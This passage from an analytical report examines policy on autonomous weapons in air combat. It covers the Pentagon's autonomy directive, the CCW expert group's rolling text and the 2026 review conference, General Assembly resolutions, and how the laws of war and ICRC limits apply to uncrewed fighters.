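A team that chooses new targets after losing its link is autonomous under any reading of the directive. Finishing an attack that the pilot approved before the link failed is different, because a person selected the target. The 2012 version had a sentence against choosing new targets without a link, which the 2023 version omits. The omission may matter little, since a drone designed to keep choosing targets has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review, but the old sentence gave engineers a clear rule to design to.

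The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may not cover a drone that has lost contact, because it applies only to operator-supervised weapons and nobody can supervise a drone without a working link. However, the definition of "operator-supervised" may concern how the weapon was designed, rather than whether its link works at a given moment. If the exemption does require a working link, an enemy would have a reason to jam it, as in the lost-link game, because the drone could not then defend itself without a senior review.

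### What the Air Force has said about CCAs

The Air Force's statement that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon puts CCAs in the semi-autonomous category. General White's "pilot-defined parameters" for the firing sequence also fit that category if the pilot has selected the target or a specific group of targets, but not if the parameters only describe an area and a type of aircraft.

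The Air Force's promise covers how it will use the aircraft, not what their software can do. Frank Kendall's remark in 2024 that he would trust software to decide whether to launch suggests that later leaders could take a different view. The directive provides some protection against a sudden change, because commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions, but a waiver could remove that protection in a war. Because the Pentagon does not discuss particular weapons, it is also hard to find out whether any CCA has gone through the review.

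### A brake or a permit?

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and objects to its waiver and definitions. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that the directive could facilitate such weapons instead of controlling them.

Supporters partly agree about the effect but approve of it. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. A former official from that office writes in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden. The former official also argues that the war in Ukraine has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because jamming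 can disable remotely piloted ones.

A demanding review may have stopped bad proposals early, or programmes may have avoided it by calling their weapons semi-autonomous. The 2019 statement that no weapon had needed a review is consistent with either explanation. Both sides' arguments would be easier to judge if the Pentagon published at least the number of reviews and their results.

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, also raised the question of who judges reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons. Under the directive, the Pentagon would run the tests and judge the results itself.

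Members of Congress are trying to shape the rewrite. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked in a letter whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern that AI might generate target lists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". The extension would bring the directive closer to what Bondar and Mande want.

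Liang reports that the Senate committee's version would write the review into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Weapons would have to allow supervision, give people a way to intervene, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. An uncrewed fighter that divided approved targets could probably meet those conditions by keeping a log, but one that went on choosing targets after losing its link would have trouble because nobody could take control of it.

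## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive applies only to the US armed forces. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but not on binding rules for them.

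### The expert group and its rolling text

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts that any of them can join (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations meeting report (2025). The last four words let states that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as states that did not want one.

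The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced this draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on, so delegates called it the "rolling text". In March 2026, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The group adopted its final report on 4 September.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The final report describes a combination "operating together" that can find and attack a target and cause "loss of life" without a human operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network of sensors and computers that changes from one attack to the next, so nobody could say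 in advance exactly what the weapon consists of.

A person approved the MQ-28's shot in the Australian missile test, so the arrangement falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. If software had approved the shot, the fighter that found the target and the radar aircraft might both have counted as parts of such a weapon.

The phrase "loss of life" does not necessarily exclude a UCAV that attacks only other drones, because the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and a missile that can destroy a drone can usually destroy a crewed fighter too. The case for exclusion is stronger for interceptors that only ram or net small drones.

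The draft that went into the last session would have banned weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The draft also included four specific measures for human judgement and control, and required realistic testing.

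A few delegations then changed the text at the last minute. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said that important paragraphs had disappeared, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. France listed subjects missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These statements come from an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

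### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, held about every five years, had to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), who wants new rules, gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November. A clear majority then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night, the majority gradually gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

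The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will the parties decide whether it becomes a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

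The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any party can still block the result. The mandate is still close to what the United States had requested at the preparatory meeting, which was several years of further work and the "elaboration of an instrument" informed by voluntary exchanges.

States that want a treaty could bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65 states, can call a conference to consider a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By mid-November, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But Article 8 also calls for the full participation of the states at such a conference in agreeing on a protocol, which an opponent could read as another veto. States could instead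 negotiate a separate treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997.

### The General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

In the UN General Assembly no state has a veto, but its resolutions on this subject do not bind anyone.

| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views |
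| December 2024 | 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Arranged consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged the expert group to finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three resolutions and China abstained each time. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The first resolution led to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General that gathers the views of governments and other organisations.

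States that vote for a resolution do not always support a treaty. The 2025 resolution received 164 votes in favour, but campaigners counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called in October 2023 for a treaty by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* calls this timeline unprecedented. In den Bosch said in March 2026 that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August, but the new mandate in practice rules out a CCW treaty before the end of 2028.

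### Why states disagree

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. Supporters argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria also fears that each country will interpret those laws in its own way. The ICRC (2026) adds that common rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also said the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States wants states to spell out how existing rules apply and compare their practice voluntarily. India worries about stigmatising a technology that is still changing, and would like more time for discussion.

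All sides accept some form of human control. According to an ICRC submission to the Secretary-General, the expert group agreed in 2023 that such control is needed to comply with the law. Russia also calls it an important element but wants each state to choose its form. China has long proposed banning only weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that would evolve on their own, so its ban would not cover an uncrewed fighter with a working off switch.

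Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' position mainly to innovation, military advantage and status. A hypothetical game shows why military advantage makes agreement hard. Two states each decide whether to keep people approving targets or leave the decision to software. If both keep people, each gets 3, and if both use software, each gets 1. If only one uses software, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better with software whatever the other does, although both do better if they both keep people than if they both use software.

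A treaty can change this if states can detect cheating. Suppose the other side has probability *d* of discovering the cheating in time to respond, and that its response reduces both sides' payoffs to 1. The average payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the payoff from complying once *d* exceeds one-third. Detection that reliable may be hard to achieve because an aircraft that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. But if commanders dislike weapons they cannot predict, the payoff from cheating may be less than 4.

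South Korea and Japan want to keep negotiations in the CCW because the major military powers take part. The landmine treaty partly supports both sides of that argument. It greatly reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but several European countries have recently left it because they feel threatened by Russia.

### What existing law requires

The law of war puts three main duties on people who plan and carry out attacks.

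- **Distinction:** they may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. Its detailed rules mainly protect civilians on the ground, and for combat in the air it requires "all reasonable precautions". Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, covers much of what the protocol leaves out. It also binds the United States, which has not joined the protocol.

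Software can help verify targets, for example by comparing a radar track with airline schedules. Proportionality is harder to automate because the military advantage of an attack depends on the situation. In the lost-link game, Blue counted the loss of an airliner as equal to 50 enemy aircraft. A designer who wrote that figure into the software would be making a legal judgement years before anyone knew the purpose of the attack.

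*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This seems right for air combat, since some airspace contains no civilians. Existing law may still not be enough, because specific limits on place or time may be easier to apply than the general duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

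Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States do these reviews themselves, and no international body checks them. Countries outside the protocol can also review their weapons, as the United States does.

A software update may change the tactics of a team of aircraft, which makes it unclear when a weapon counts as new. The United States and France both said after the September session that the group still had to work out how to review modified systems. Sari adds that under the new definition, sensors and computers might also need review simply because they could feed into an autonomous attack.

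### The Red Cross limits, applied to the air

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, place, time and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can step in.

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus is a military objective only while it carries troops, so software could attack it after the soldiers have left. An enemy fighter aircraft is always military. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. Weapons that recognise fighter aircraft or tanks would probably fall outside that ban, even though they might kill the pilot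 or crew.

There are also fewer civilians in the sky than in a city, and governments often close airspace in wartime. These are good reasons to treat air combat more permissively than ground combat.

The most serious objection is that software may misidentify an airliner. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. In 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176. Because people made both mistakes, the cases aren't evidence that software would do worse, but they show that a rule about types of target gives no protection when the identification is wrong.

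The danger depends heavily on the mix of aircraft in the area. Suppose, for illustration, that software recognises 99% of enemy fighters and mistakes 1% of airliners for fighters. Where there are 100 fighters for every airliner, about one in 10,000 of the aircraft it labels as fighters is an airliner. Where there are 20 airliners for every fighter, about one in six is. The software is equally accurate in both places, so only a limit on where it operates prevents the second case.

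A limit on where a weapon may attack needs a limit on time, because an airliner covers about 15 kilometres a minute and can reach an empty area from 150 kilometres away in ten minutes. The number of attacks also matters. In the busy area, a single attack has a one-in-six chance of hitting an airliner, but four attacks have a better than even chance of hitting at least one, if the errors are independent. A requirement to consult a person after the first shot would therefore remove much of the risk.

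Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. This is a smaller problem for missiles than for guns, because a missile that targets aircraft is unlikely to pick out a parachutist. Protecting a crew that is trying to surrender in a damaged aircraft is harder. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers. Surrender in the air is rare and has no signal that every air force recognises, so even a human opponent might miss it. A pilot could still understand a radio call or lowered landing gear, whereas software could respond only if its designers had planned for such signals. The law generally permits attacks on an enemy who is retreating but has not surrendered.

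Team behaviour matters mainly for the ban on unpredictable weapons. A team that randomises its route, or draws lots to divide four approved targets, may be unpredictable to the enemy but not in the legal sense, because its commander still knows what it will attack. A team with learned behaviour is different if it can develop habits in untested situations. Each aircraft might pass a review individually while the team does something unexpected, such as chasing a target out of the approved area because every member follows another. A fixed boundary that each aircraft enforces for itself would prevent that particular failure. The ICRC (2026) lists swarms, along with AI in targeting, among the trends that could erode existing legal limits.

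### What the United States and China said in November

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

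The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even in writing, Bessent's sentence would not specify what "involved" means. The word covers both a pilot who approves each target and an officer who marks out an area and lets the aircraft choose targets inside it.
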